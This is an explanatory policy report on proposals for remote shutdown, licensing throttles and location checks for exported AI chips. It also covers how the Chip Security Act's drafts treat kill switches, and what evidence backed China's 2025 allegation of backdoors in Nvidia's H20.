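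The operators of an offline data centre that exists to keep secrets might also object to sending out thousands of random-looking numbers that they cannot interpret, even though the amount of data is tiny. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, which fits a chip with roughly 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need about 160 kilobytes.

Losing the signing keys would be much worse. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips that depended on them would stop for good, whereas anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. The maker would build the public keys into the circuits, where no later update could change them. This protects the owner and the regulator from a chipmaker that changes its mind, but it also means a software update couldn't fix the chips if the keys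 were stolen.

### Slowing a chip to 1%

A licensing scheme can limit an unlicensed chip without stopping it completely. O'Gara and colleagues divide any licensing scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle, which is whatever limits the chip when the licence runs out. The throttle could restrict everything the chip does, or only one function, such as moving data to and from memory.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by the research organisation RAND for chips that drop to 1% of their computing performance when their licence expires. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100, and a training run that normally took a month would take more than eight years. The owner could still use the chips for small jobs, and perhaps to request a new licence, but the slowdown would be a kill switch for anyone training a large model.

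RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock features of some Xeon server processors. The locked features included circuits for encryption, compression and moving data (Killian, *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*). Intel On Demand shows that a large chipmaker was willing to sell hardware whose functions depended on a licence. It is weaker evidence about remote shutdown, because a Xeon without the extra licences still worked as a processor. Buyers also knew what they were getting and could pay more for a fully unlocked version.

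Intel On Demand now looks like a weaker precedent than it did when RAND cited it. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports, and its newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Killian thinks the likely reason was that customers disliked paying extra to use parts of a product they had already bought. If so, the failure was commercial rather than technical, but a chipmaker considering operating licences would have to worry about both kinds.

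Nvidia itself sells something closer to the RAND scheme. Its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes software for running virtual desktops and workstations on the company's graphics chips. An unlicensed machine starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general-purpose computing on its chips. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. The restrictions disappear once the machine obtains a licence, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

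This is a lapse design that is already on the market, but it applies to particular software products, and in some set-ups Nvidia relies on the customer's contract instead of technical enforcement. It is also lenient, giving the user full performance when the machine starts and the countdown begins, whereas Petrie's chips do nothing until they have a licence. Nvidia's version is adequate for collecting fees from businesses that mostly intend to pay, but Nvidia did not design it to stop smugglers.

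### When a location check becomes a kill switch

In the location checks that IAPS and CSET recommend, the landmark server times the chip's response and doesn't need to send the result to the chip.

A geofence needs the result of the location check to reach the chip. The chip could do the timing, by sending a random number to a landmark server and measuring how long the signed answer takes, or the server could do the timing and send the chip a signed confirmation. In both cases the chip waits for an answer, and its designers have to decide what it does if none arrives.

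A geofence is useless against smugglers unless the chip slows down or stops when it can't confirm its location. Otherwise, a smuggler can unplug the network cable and keep using the chip at full speed. But this also makes the location check an operating licence, because whoever runs the landmark servers can slow or stop the chip by not answering it.

Suppose the server in Johor has to confirm its location once a week, and the US government controls the only landmark servers it trusts. One Monday, those landmark servers stop responding. The server in Johor hasn't moved and its owner has broken no rule, but it stops working by the following Monday. The chip can't distinguish this from being in Shenzhen without a connection, and the owner has no other way to prove its location to it. This shutdown requires no stop command, firmware change or false statement about where the chip is.

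*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that whoever controls the landmarks can decide which locations are allowed, and can also single out a chip by having the landmarks ignore its messages, if those messages identify it. The paper suggests anonymous messages and landmarks run by several countries as partial remedies. Without such measures, the landmarks' operator could use a geofence to switch off one customer's chips as easily as a whole country's.

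A geofence would also shut down some chips because of harmless faults. In the earlier invented example, 297 of the silent chips had honest owners, and any of those that had merely lost their connection would stop working. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a restricted country whenever a measurement can't rule that out. That is a reasonable way to choose which sites to inspect, but a chip that applied the same rule automatically might shut down because a congested network slowed its replies, especially in a place as close to China as Hanoi.

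A regulator could also connect location to shutdown without a geofence. If a chip had both an ordinary location check and an operating licence, an official could decline to renew the licence when the chip failed the check. A person would make that decision and could call the owner first, but a chip whose licence ran out would still shut down, as it would with a geofence. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes using operating licences to enforce limits on location.

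A chip with only a location check would keep running if it got no reply. A location feature is a kill switch if it makes the chip stop working when no reply comes.

### What chips already have

CNAS (2024) found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the features that on-chip rules would need. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Ansari adds that the H100 has counters for its calculations, data transfers and power use, though these are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them.

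The following table combines these accounts with Petrie's for a chip like the H100.

| Part | On the chip now | Still needed for a kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | The chip's own secret key and the maker's public key | A licensing authority's public key |
| Firmware | Signed, with rollback protection | Code that checks licences |
| Memory | Some secure storage | Possibly more room for used licences |
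| Meter | Counters built for debugging | Protection against tampering |
| Default on failure | Refuses to start with unsigned firmware | A rule to stop or slow down without a licence |
| Updates | The owner can usually refuse | A way to make them compulsory |

Several of the missing parts are software. A chipmaker could probably put the licence check, the new default and the authority's public key in one signed update. The main obstacle for chips already in use is therefore that their owners can refuse the update.

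For new chips, the maker could install the licensing firmware at the factory and set the rollback protection to reject older versions. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests legally requiring the update or, failing that, making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. These incentives would work on a company that expects to keep buying from Nvidia, but not on the owners of smuggled chips already in China, who could keep the old firmware indefinitely.

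A compulsory update can itself be a kill switch. In one version of the flexible design, a separate processor beside the AI chip would block the chip unless the owner installed new firmware at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would keep the security up to date, but it would also let whoever signed the updates stop the chip by withholding a valid update, even if the firmware contained no operating licence.

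### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, the company said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop users from removing the limit, and that they would not be able to go back to an older driver.

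Nvidia accidentally broke the limit after only a few weeks. In March it released a test driver containing internal development code that removed the limit in some configurations. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, confirmed that cards with the new driver could mine at full speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* reported that Nvidia admitted the mistake and withdrew the driver.

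By then people had copies. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and the driver had no expiry date, so owners could keep using it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that every earlier driver for the card had included the limit, so owners had no unrestricted version to go back to until Nvidia supplied one. The damage was partial, because the driver was for Windows, industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

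The signature system correctly confirmed that the driver came from Nvidia, so nobody had to defeat it. Operating licences in firmware could fail in the same way. Petrie warns that one faulty release could let owners run chips outside the scheme indefinitely if the chips' rollback protection still allowed that release. The maker could fix the fault and block the old version, but only on chips whose owners installed the fix, and an owner who wanted to escape the licence wouldn't install it.

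The mining limit was harder to build in one respect, because it had to recognise a particular kind of calculation. Petrie thinks operating licences would probably be simpler, since they treat all work alike. But more people would look for the next mistake, because an unlocked AI chip would be worth far more to a smuggler than an unlocked RTX 3060. Smith estimates that an unlocked 3060 could earn about $5 a day.

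### How long it would take

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept for the firmware design in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, both new and existing chips could have the firmware within a year. Petrie called the estimate rough because the relevant details of the chips aren't public.

That best case would have meant deployment in 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still rated built-in off-switches "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari gave remote slowing or disabling the same technical rating, but called it politically "speculative" because many governments would not accept another country's power to disable their chips. Ansari rated software location checks one step higher, as needing engineering work but no fundamental research.

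The two assessments are closer than they look. Ansari considers licensing near-term if it builds on security features chips already have, which is roughly what Petrie's firmware design does. The longer estimate applies to a version that could resist a government with physical access to the chips. Ansari bases the ratings on a review of published work and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree, so they are a fair guide to what is public but don't cover what a chipmaker has built privately.

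Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop new hardware, and that the chips would take another four years to become common enough. If work began in December 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate comes from the 2024 CNAS report, which is also Petrie's source for a figure of two to four years, so the two numbers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

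Four years is a plausible time for new chips to come to provide most of the computing power. Petrie cites research which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months. If that continued for four years, today's chips would then provide less than 4% of the total, even if none of them wore out.

Most of these estimates assume that the chipmaker wants to cooperate. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues called research on operating licences for AI chips "nascent" and listed basic open questions, including what to meter and how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. Location checks had fewer obstacles, and Nvidia had one in use by the end of 2026. A government that wanted both could therefore require location checks years before it could rely on an off-switch that a determined owner couldn't remove.

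## What would the Chip Security Act require, and does it rule out a kill switch?

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would make the Commerce Department require checks against smuggling for AI chips sold abroad. It had not become law by early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the House version. The text has changed enough that people citing "the bill" may mean different rules. The first version required location verification and ordered a study of ways to interfere with smuggled chips. A June 2026 version would accept inspections instead of location software, and its kill-switch clause does less than some of the bill's supporters claim.

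### The proposals of spring 2025

In early May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters he was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. The start-up rule would have been a kill switch, because a chip that won't start is useless to whoever has it. The rule resembles Petrie's operating licences.

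Cotton's U.S. Senate bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), followed on 8 May and had no start-up rule. It would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip, and every computer containing one, before export. Export licence holders would also have to promptly report to BIS any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

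The bill's second stage could have gone much further. It required the Secretary to study within a year, in coordination with the Defense Department, what other mechanisms to add. The study had to cover "workload verification methods", or ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The bill defined neither phrase. Modifying a chip's functionality could mean cutting its links to other chips, slowing it to 1% of its speed or stopping it altogether. Workload verification might have helped with remote rental, but it would have required an outsider to learn something about what customers were doing.

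If the Secretary judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, the bill required the Secretary to mandate them on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. Congress would not have needed to vote again. The Secretary could choose mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate. The bill therefore allowed a single official to impose a kill switch within about three years, though it didn't order one. People who suspect that location checks are a first step towards remote shutdown can reasonably cite this version.

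The White House's AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations from July 2025, was more modest. It recommended that the Commerce Department and other offices work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. That item set no deadline and didn't propose disabling chips. Huizenga has said the bill "directly supports" the plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. That is fair for location checks, but the plan is weak evidence that the administration supports the bill. A year later, the administration still had not publicly stated its views on the bill, according to a press report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

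### How the House rewrote the bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Chip Security Act* (2025) included a clause on kill switches by 15 July 2025. China's regulator summoned Nvidia about two weeks later, so the clause was not a response to the summons. The July draft is a marked-up copy with both old and new wording, so a clean draft from 29 August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), is a better guide to what the House drafters wanted. The August draft's list of methods to study includes neither workload verification nor changes to a chip's functionality.

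In June 2026, Huizenga offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares it with the two earlier texts.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
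| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Permit location verification | Verify whether a chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods named | None | Inspections, company certifications, pings | Inspections, company attestations, pings |
| Workload checks and changes to functionality | The Secretary must study both | Not listed | Not listed |
| Further mechanisms after a study | The Secretary must require those judged appropriate | The Secretary must require those identified | The Secretary may require them |
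| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clause keeping other export-control powers | No | No | Yes |
| Clause on chips inside the US | No | No | Yes |

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary adds. This makes the June 2026 requirement narrower than the original one. If the server licensed for Johor was found in Penang, held by a different Malaysian company, the Senate bill would have required a licence holder who learned of this to report it. The mechanism in the June amendment only has to show whether the server has illegally gone to a destination of concern.

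Verification under the Act doesn't have to involve software. One option is periodic on-site audits. Another is for a company headquartered in the US, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable to state periodically that all the chips are accounted for. The third is ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server. The Secretary could also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. The rules could vary by region and by company, so a Malaysian cloud company's chips might have to answer pings, while an American cloud company in Japan might only have to sign a statement.

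Public descriptions of the bill often make it sound stricter than it is. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Under the June text, many chips might never carry a tag. The *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes technical measures to "detect and prevent" smuggling. Inspections, attestations and pings can help detect smuggling, but they can prevent it only by deterring smugglers.

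Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspection option's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The staged inspection alleged in the Supermicro case illustrates this risk. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The Secretary could fix the problem by requiring short-notice visits in the regulations.

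The June amendment also lets the Commerce Department require less. The version that a House committee approved in March, which Rehman quotes, required checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires them only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress. The March version also required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The June text makes that duty optional by providing that the rule "may include" it.

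If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, the department would have to send its recommendations to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and issue a final rule by the end of the year. Any enhanced mechanisms could follow as late as the end of 2030. The original 180-day deadline would have required location verification by the end of June 2027. Rehman considers the new deadlines far too long and assumes that industry pressure extended them.

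In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, by then a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is unconfirmed, but it became easier to believe later that month, when Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies must use its own location-checking tool.

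The rules do not cover chips inside the United States. This spares American data centres the cost, but a smuggler could buy chips from an American distributor and ship them abroad without declaring them. Those chips might have no location check unless the maker had put the same firmware on everything it sold.

### What the kill-switch clause does

The clause on kill switches is a rule of construction, an instruction about how to interpret the rest of a law. In the June amendment, it provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully" is not in the August 2025 draft, so the newer text would allow a small loss of security. Nvidia and the bill's supporters disagree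 about, among other things, how much a location check would weaken a chip's security.

The clause covers any mechanism that would hinder a chip's functionality, including Foster's start-up rule, Petrie's operating licences and a throttle that cuts the chip to 1% of its speed. But it only says that the section doesn't direct the Secretary to require such mechanisms, which doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring them.

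Supporters of the bill have said that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause contains no such prohibition, but there is a good argument that it would have much the same effect. A federal department can only impose requirements that some law authorises. The basic requirement in the June amendment is a mechanism that verifies whether a chip has been diverted, and a kill switch doesn't verify anything. If the Secretary demanded one anyway, Nvidia could reply that the clause rules out reading the requirement to include a kill switch.

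The rest of the list helps the supporters too. The same opening words, about what the section does not direct the Secretary to do, introduce the clause on chips inside the United States and another on companies such as TSMC that make chips but don't design them. The drafters presumably meant to exempt those chips and companies rather than leave the Secretary free to include them. If the opening words create exemptions there, they should also create one for kill switches.

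Sceptics can point out that Congress usually writes "may not" when it wants to prohibit something, and could easily have done so here. The earlier drafts also referred only to duties. The July 2025 clause was about "directing" the Secretary to act, and the August version was about "requiring" the Secretary to act.

The provisions on enhanced mechanisms offer a better argument that the bill leaves room for a kill switch. The June amendment orders another study within two years, which must cover any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of chips. A lock that stops smuggled chips from working would be such a method. The Secretary "may" then require enhanced mechanisms, so a Secretary who required a lock would be doing so by choice and not under direction. The problem was smaller in the August 2025 version, which obliged the Secretary to require whatever enhancements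 the study identified, because a clause about duties clearly applied to that step. Replacing "shall" with "may" therefore weakened the industry's protection against a kill switch, although the change looks like a concession to industry.

A companion clause preserves any other enforcement authority the government has under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the chip controls, or under any other law. BIS already attaches conditions to export licences. If existing law lets it make an operating licence one of those conditions, the Chip Security Act would leave that power in place.

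The companion clause follows the same opening words, so it literally means only that nothing directs the Secretary to limit those other powers. The drafters almost certainly meant that the powers survive. This supports the view that they used "direct" loosely throughout the list, which helps the bill's supporters on the first point. But if those powers survive, supporters can't use the list to show that kill switches are forbidden under every law.

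Nvidia might also find it hard to enforce even the generous reading. The June amendment adopts a section of the 2018 law that exempts export-control decisions from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal rules. A company could still argue that the Secretary had acted entirely outside the law, but courts rarely accept that argument when the wording is ambiguous.

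It is therefore wrong to say that the Act "explicitly forbids" a kill switch. The supporters' reading is probably right for the basic requirement, which gives the Secretary no good basis for demanding one. That reading is doubtful for the enhanced mechanisms, and it doesn't apply to powers under other laws. The clause also doesn't stop a chipmaker from installing a kill switch voluntarily. A sentence saying that the Secretary may not require a kill switch under this or any other law would settle most of this, but neither the 2025 texts nor the June amendment contains such a sentence.

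A separate clause says the Act does not direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. This fits CSET's preference for firmware. The clause refers only to location verification, so it does not limit kill switches, even though the most tamper-resistant kill switches would need new hardware.

Under the basic requirement, a smuggled chip would keep running. If the final rule included the optional reporting duty, BIS would learn that the chip's check had failed, after a reasonable time for repair.

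### Who would keep the record of chips

All these versions would allow the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current end-user of each. BIS would presumably run it. The Secretary could also verify a chip's ownership and location in any way he or she thought appropriate. This would give BIS something close to the register CSET recommends.

The group that would have to supply the data has grown. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary could demand it only from those with an export licence or other authorisation. The August 2025 text included a drafter's bracketed question about what record the Secretary was supposed to maintain. By June 2026, the text would let the Secretary demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting a covered chip, or in transferring it under a licence. For the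 Johor server, this could include Nvidia, the server maker, the distributor and the firm that guards the building. Refusing would count as a violation of the 2018 export-control law.

Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, which might interfere with location verification. The June amendment requires the Secretary to explain how the rules would apply in those countries and to be flexible where necessary. It also applies the confidentiality rules of the 2018 law to the information that BIS collects.

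Keeping the record would be optional. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty on AI. A record could not disable a chip, but it would help a government that later wanted to, because anyone issuing operating licences would first need to know which chips existed and who had them.

The record might reveal little about rented chips. The June amendment doesn't define "current end-user", so for a server in Johor the term could mean the Malaysian cloud company or the Chinese developer renting from it. The amendment requires an initial study of ways to verify whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows the study covers only diversion.

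The June amendment requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which already help review export licence applications, on the initial study, the basic requirement, the enhanced mechanisms and any waiver. The Senate bill gave the Defense Department a part in the later studies, and the August 2025 draft named no other department. Under the amendment, none of the three departments would have a veto, so Commerce could require a mechanism even if the State Department thought it would offend Malaysia. The Defense Department would also have to report to Congress every year on how China's Rocket Force, the military branch that operates most of the country's missiles, uses AI.

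The Commerce Secretary could waive any of the requirements, including the checks themselves. The Secretary would first have to find that the requirement was an undue burden on US competitiveness and inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers had not dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. The drafters evidently worried that customers who disliked the checks would buy foreign chips instead.

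### From a House committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, the week after the Supermicro indictment came out. Ripon Advance reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Committees sometimes take a voice vote first and a recorded one later, which may explain the difference. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the US needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

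Supporters then tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. Huizenga had drafted an amendment for this purpose in August 2025, but the bill was still pending the next year, so he tried again with an amendment in June 2026. Offering an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote on it. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July.

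Senators separately planned in mid-July to include the Chip Security Act in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the leaders of a bill agree on, according to the report on Senator Banks' site. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

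By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three in the final defence bill. Faisal says Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Scott endorsed the measures on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Jensen Huang. It was the first time he had signalled his support, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal summarises the Chip Security Act at this stage as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests companies would still have an alternative to location checks.

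House Republicans then published a new defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It would cap total shipments of certain chips to mainland China and Macau at 50% of the volume sold for US use, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). It would also require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies based or registered in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The RIA Novosti report doesn't mention location checks, so it doesn't show whether the new bill includes the Chip Security Act or changes the kill-switch clause again.

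## What did China allege about Nvidia's H20, and what was the evidence?

China's complaint about the H20 grew out of this American debate. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. At the time, the Senate's version of the Chip Security Act still called for a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. The regulator cited American lawmakers and unnamed American experts, but no test of the H20. No public evidence since then has shown that H20s report their location to anyone, or that anyone can shut them down remotely.

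### A chip designed around the rules

Nvidia has redesigned its chips for China as Washington has tightened export controls. After BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), these exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. BIS restricted them too in 2023, partly by limiting a chip's total processing performance, and Nvidia announced the H20 that November.

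The H20 is a modified H100 with fewer cores, the units that do the calculations, but it keeps very fast memory. This makes it better suited to running trained models, called inference, than to training new ones. A chip doing inference often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so having fewer cores matters less.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell H20s to China, NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a securities filing. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its bandwidth for links to other chips, which were the strengths Nvidia had left in the design. The government said it was worried that H20s could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia at first expected charges of $5.5 billion, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The eventual charge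 was $4.5 billion, in a quarter when Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (NVIDIA, 2025).

The Trump administration reversed course in July and began issuing licences. In August it announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, but Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China for the quarter that had just ended, Fortune (2025) reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by publicly describing the H20 as not advanced and saying that selling it could curb Huawei's growth. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese scepticism about the chip then rose sharply, and that China's Ministry of Commerce denied having asked for its return.

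### The summons of 31 July 2025

In a one-paragraph statement, translated by Geopolitechs, the regulator said that "serious security issues" had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips, but named none. It then said that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain "the security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials, but didn't specify which.

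Translations of the key sentence differ. Geopolitechs refers to mature technologies "for" computing chips, while heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) places them "in" Nvidia's chips. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, wrote in English that the technologies of Nvidia chips "have matured". A technology can be mature without being installed, so the sentence doesn't clearly allege that the H20 contains one. The regulator's demand for an explanation comes closer to an accusation because it presupposes that the chip has backdoor risks.

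Some press coverage removed the ambiguity. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the regulator had asserted a backdoor vulnerability because of technologies "built into the chip". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted a news report that said the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking". Readers of either report could reasonably have thought that somebody had examined an H20 and found something.

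The regulator cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies an article in each that lets officials summon a company when they discover significant risks. A summons is not normally a penalty. The fines that could follow were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company, equal to about two minutes of Nvidia's average H20 sales in early 2025.

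The real threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. In March 2023 the same regulator opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Micron failed less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and private companies became wary of them too. The regulator had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, but Chinese buyers knew what had happened to Micron.

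### Which Americans did the regulator mean?

The lawmakers were probably Senator Cotton and Representative Foster. CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, linked the summons to Cotton's bill. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) pointed to Foster's proposal and to the AI Action Plan, which the White House had released the week before.

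heise online found it unclear which experts the regulator meant. The best candidates for the tracking claim are in Reuters' May 2025 report on Foster's plan. Foster said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products, and independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. For remote shutdown, the closest match is the research literature, such as the 2024 CNAS study of existing chip features and Petrie's plan for operating licences.

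CNAS and Petrie were describing what a chipmaker could build from existing parts, and Foster wanted a law because Nvidia wasn't already doing it. Somebody in Beijing could have condensed their statements into the claim that the technologies were mature. If Nvidia's chips had been reporting their locations to the US government, BIS would probably not have lost track of several hundred thousand of them. An intelligence agency might keep such an ability secret from export officials, but nobody has produced evidence of that either.

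Later evidence supports the tracking claim more than the shutdown claim. By late 2026 Nvidia was using its Fleet Intelligence tool to check the location of chips abroad, so the experts who thought tracking was feasible were right. That doesn't mean H20s were being tracked in July 2025, and Huang called Fleet Intelligence "new technology" in his written testimony to the Senate (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Ansari could still find no working prototype of a built-in off-switch in April 2026, nine months after the regulator's experts had supposedly called the technology mature.

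### What could prove or refute the charge

Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons. A spokesperson told the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that its chips should not have backdoors either. Nvidia had an interest in denying the charge, though it also stood to lose a great deal if someone then found a backdoor. The denial covers the chips as they were, not what a later signed update might add.

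Outside specialists had little evidence to assess. Global Relay's *China raises concerns over “serious security issues” with Nvidia chips* reported that technology experts were sceptical, and heise online knew of no confirmation. Schneier repeated the accusation without assessing it technically, and a reader asked whether what China alleged was possible. None of them reported examining an H20, so their doubts are weaker evidence than a laboratory test would be.

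China was well placed to run such tests because it already had many H20s. The simplest first test would be to monitor network traffic, since any report of an H20's location would normally have to leave through the server and cross the owner's network. Testers could record every message from an H20 server for several weeks and trace each one to the program that sent it. Encryption would hide what a message contained, but not that the server had sent it or where it went. Finding the chip secretly replying to a distant server would be strong evidence of tracking.

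They could test for an expiring permission by running some H20s with no outside connection. If the chips stopped after a consistent amount of work and recovered only when reconnected, they would probably contain something like an operating licence. If the chips kept running for two years, that would rule out any permission that lapsed sooner.

Neither experiment would find a stop command that nobody had yet sent, so testers would also need to study the firmware. They could copy it from the chip and look for code that checks licences, counts down an allowance or obeys an undocumented command. Signing prevents owners from changing the firmware but not from reading it, although encryption could hide some parts. The regulator could have asked Nvidia for the source code, built the firmware from it, and compared the result with the firmware on H20s bought from ordinary dealers, in case Nvidia showed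 inspectors a clean version and sold another.

A function hidden in the circuits would be much harder to find among billions of transistors. Testers also couldn't guess their way to triggering a command that needed a secret signing key. The allegation is therefore easier to prove than to refute. One suspicious message or piece of code that other laboratories could reproduce would be strong evidence of a backdoor, whereas each clean result could only make a backdoor less likely.

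By early December 2026, no proof of a backdoor in the H20 had appeared in public. The regulator had published no firmware analysis, no network records and no example of an H20 that someone had located or stopped remotely. Whatever materials Nvidia submitted are also not public, so outsiders can't check the company's side. The regulator has had sixteen months to produce proof, which would have embarrassed Washington and given Chinese companies a good reason to buy domestic chips. Its silence is moderately strong evidence that it didn't find a backdoor, although a government might keep a real one secret while it worked out how to protect its own systems.

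### The trackers were in the shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* suggested that China's suspicions might have had some basis.

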